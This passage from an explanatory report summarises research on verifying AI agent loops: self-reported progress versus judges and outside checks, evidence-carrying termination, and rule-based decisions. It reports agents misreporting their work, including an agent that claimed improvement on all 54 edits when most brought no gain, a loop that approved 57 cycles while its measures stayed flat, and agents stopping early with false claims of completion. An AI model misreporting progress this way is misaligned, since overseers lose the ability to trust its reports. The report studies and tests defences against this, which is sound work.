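A second model may still fail if the evidence it needs isn't in anything it can read. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studies this problem in an experiment where an agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep it or return to the previous version.

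A simulation of users calculated the signups from four features of the site, namely whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. The agent couldn't access the simulation. There were three evaluators:

- The agent's own report, which kept any edit that the agent described as an improvement.
- A transcript-only judge, a stronger model that read the site's files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could put people off.
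- An outside check, which kept an edit only if the simulated signups rose.

The site began with an average of 33 signups. Each evaluator controlled three runs of six edits. The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 edits, but 56% of them brought no gain.

| Evaluator | Edits without a gain that it kept | Improvements it rejected | Highest average signups | Final average signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
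| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95 | 77 |
| Transcript-only judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100 | 87 |
| Outside check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113 | 113 |

The judge was better than the agent's own report, but 4 of the 9 edits it kept (44%) lowered signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. It once approved a new banner and list of benefits as a clean change, and signups fell by 23. It could calculate the size of the page but had no way to predict how strongly these users would react to it.

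To test this explanation, Park and Choi gave the agent a second task with five written requirements, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge could check all five by reading the files, and it no longer accepted anything wrongly. The agent's own report was still useless, since half of the edits it approved brought no gain.

The outside check's zeros were guaranteed, because it kept only edits that raised the same figure used to score it. The informative results are that the judge made errors on the first task and none on the second. The benefit also seems to have come from the check's decisions, not from the numbers it sent back to the agent. In three further runs, the check told the agent only whether it had kept the edit, and the site still reached an average of 110 signups.

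This is a small pilot with one agent, one judge model and three runs per evaluator. The researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so they largely determined how often a sensible-looking edit would fail. They argue that real tests of websites often contradict expert opinion, but the 44% is weak evidence of how often a judge would be wrong elsewhere. They also changed their definition of a wrongful acceptance after registering the study. The original definition covered only edits with exactly zero effect. Every edit that the first two evaluators wrongly kept did harm, so under that definition all three would have had a rate of zero.

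Signups were also an imperfect goal. One edit removed the email confirmation step, and the judge rejected it because it would bring in unverified signups. Many website owners would have agreed, but the study counted the rejection as an error because signups rose by 7.

### Evidence-Carrying Termination

The outside check in that experiment needed a number to compare, but many tasks end with a report instead. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), in which ordinary code checks whether the agent's records support its report. The agent can't declare the task complete until the report passes.

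Suppose the manager wants to know how much the average wait rose between April and June. The process has four parts:

1. **Contract.** Before the run, someone lists what the answer must contain and what evidence counts. Here the answer needs the April average, the June average and the difference. The figures must come from this clinic's log for those months, and the only permitted calculations are averaging and subtraction.
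2. **Evidence record.** Each time the agent uses a tool, the software stores a receipt that shows what the agent requested, what came back, whether the call succeeded, and which clinic and dates the data cover.
3. **Certificate.** When the agent thinks it has finished, it submits each figure with the receipts and calculation behind it. For example, it might submit a rise of 15 minutes, citing the receipts for both months and a subtraction.
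4. **Replay.** The code checks that no required figure is missing, that every receipt exists, succeeded and covers the right clinic and month, and that the contract permits the calculation. It then repeats the calculation. If 35 − 20 gives the submitted 15, the figure passes.

The run may end as complete only if everything passes. Otherwise, the agent gets the reasons for the failure and continues. The certificate also contains digital fingerprints of the task and the evidence record, so the code can detect if either has changed.

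Liu tested ECT on artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. In the main test, the agent started each of 22 tasks three times with enough evidence and three times with some evidence missing but obtainable. One comparison system reproduced an existing controller with fairly lenient rules for accepting completion. In another, a language model read the full record and decided whether the agent could stop.

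| Controller | Premature stops (of 66 unfinished starts) | Needless continuation (of 66 finished starts) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 97 |

ECT had zero premature stops largely by design, because a stop counted as premature if the run ended without the support that ECT requires. More notably, the strict check didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. The language model made both kinds of error, as Park and Choi's judge did.

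The comparison controller ended 40 runs too early. Since neither system failed on the finished starts, the comparison controller must have completed 26 of the 66 unfinished ones, and ECT must have completed 31. ECT left the other 35 without a supported answer within the limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls. Its main effect was therefore to turn false claims of completion into visibly unfinished runs, which still helps a manager who would otherwise act on the false claim.

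ECT used an average of 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds of model time per run than the other controller. The extra cost was about a quarter of a cent. These figures don't include the work of writing the contracts.

The test tasks suited the method. Liu created most of the faults by breaking something that the certificate has to contain, for example by leaving out a required figure or citing data about the wrong subject. A checker built to enforce those requirements should catch such faults. ECT had no premature stops in 18 runs with three kinds of fault that the first study hadn't included, compared with 6 for the other controller. But these too were faults in meeting the contract, and real agents may fail in ways that no contract covers.

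ECT certifies only that the recorded evidence supports the answer under the contract. If the clinic had changed how it records arrival times, as the clinic model originally guessed it might have, the log could show a rise of 15 minutes when waits hadn't changed, and the certificate would still pass. The contract can also be incomplete. This one requires only the size of the rise in waits, so an agent could satisfy it without looking for the cause.

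### Separating the estimate from the decision

ECT takes the stopping decision away from the model altogether. A developer can also have the model supply an estimate and let ordinary code decide how to use it. Sun (2026) proposes this as a general way to build such systems in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*.

The model or another tool first estimates something relevant to the decision, such as whether there is enough information to act. An explicit rule then chooses from the permitted actions. One possible rule picks the action a with the highest utility,

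U(a) = R(a) − Σ λₖCₖ(a),

where R is the expected benefit, each Cₖ is a cost such as time or money, and λₖ is the weight given to that cost. The estimate can still vary between runs, but the same estimate always leads to the same action.

This suits the pruning decision from the start of the report, where dropping a branch made sense only if p × M was less than c. The model can estimate p, the chance that the booking software is responsible. The manager can set M and c, because they know better than the model what a wrong diagnosis would cost. If the clinic later becomes less able to afford an unnecessary hire, the manager can change M without rewriting the prompt.

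Two methods described earlier divide the work this way. In one, the software made agents answer after five useless search results, and in the other, a calibrated margin determined which branches a search could prune.

In Sun's first experiment, a small IBM model had to create calendar events from requests that might lack a date, start time, duration or list of attendees. In one version, the model decided for itself whether to create the event or ask a question. In the other, it only judged whether all four details were available, and a rule chose the action. When all four were missing, the model succeeded in 10% of runs when it chose the action itself and in 100% when the rule chose.

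Because making the judgement, choosing the action and writing the question were separate steps, a failure was also easier to find than it would have been in a single call to the model. With the small model Llama 3 8B, the second version succeeded only 75% of the time when one detail was missing. In the logs, the model had usually identified the missing detail and the rule had correctly triggered a question, but the question was about something the user had already supplied. Once Sun restricted the questions to missing details, success rose to 100%.

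A second experiment included backtracking. The system had to identify one of 200 fictional people from a partial description by asking for another detail, checking a candidate, or rejecting that candidate and trying someone else. It used separate estimates of whether it had enough information and whether it was on the right track. A failed guess can affect both estimates, because it shows that the current candidate is wrong but also narrows the list.

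In the scenario that tested this combination, the explicit rule succeeded in every run. The model succeeded in 35% of runs when it chose its own actions, and adding the decision policy to its prompt made no difference. Just retrying after each failure succeeded in 60%. In the four other scenarios, the model with the policy in its prompt scored 95% to 100%, so the rule offered little or no advantage. The tests used small models, simple tasks and hand-written rules, and a current leading model might need less help.

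A good rule can't correct a bad estimate, but separating the two would at least let the manager see the model's estimates and compare them with later results.

### When nobody can write the rule

The main objection to fixed checks is that someone has to write them for each task. A rule that defines progress for a website is useless for a clinic, and a contract for average waits doesn't help with staff complaints. Park and Choi accept this objection. They consider a separate outside check not worthwhile for short, one-off jobs or work that a model can verify by reading it. They also warn that fixing a measure early can be a mistake if nobody yet knows what counts as success.

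Open-ended goals are even harder to check with code. The manager can't list in advance the evidence needed to explain the longer waits, because most of the work is finding out which evidence matters. A contract could require a cause, a date and a supporting record, and "a nurse left in June" would satisfy all three even if the waits had grown longer before June. Code could catch that error only if someone had also thought to require that the cause come before the effect.

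A narrow measure can also block useful work. An outside check that accepts only immediate gains would reject a repair that makes a website easier to maintain but leaves signups unchanged, or a redesign that lowers signups for a week before raising them. Park and Choi suggest imposing such a rule only after the measure has been flat for a set period, so the agent can explore until then. In one real service, a loop that judged its own progress had approved all 57 cycles it evaluated while its real-world measures stayed at zero or flat. After Park and Choi added a version of their rule, the agent turned from analysis to releasing changes, but with a single case and no comparison, we can't tell whether the rule was responsible.

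For the clinic, using both is more practical. Code can confirm that two patients had the same nine o'clock slot and that the first double booking came before waits rose. A different model can look for gaps in the argument that double booking caused the longer waits. If the code and the model disagree, the system can pass the question to the manager, much as the escalation tool did for agents that encountered a locked file.

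The most direct outside check would be to fix the booking software and see whether waits fall, but real measurements are noisier than Park and Choi's simulation. Suppose the fix saves two minutes per patient and the weekly average wait varies by chance with a standard deviation of five minutes. If the manager compares one week before the fix with one week after, she or he will see a longer average wait after the fix about 39% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% would take about 34 weeks of data before the fix and 34 weeks after.
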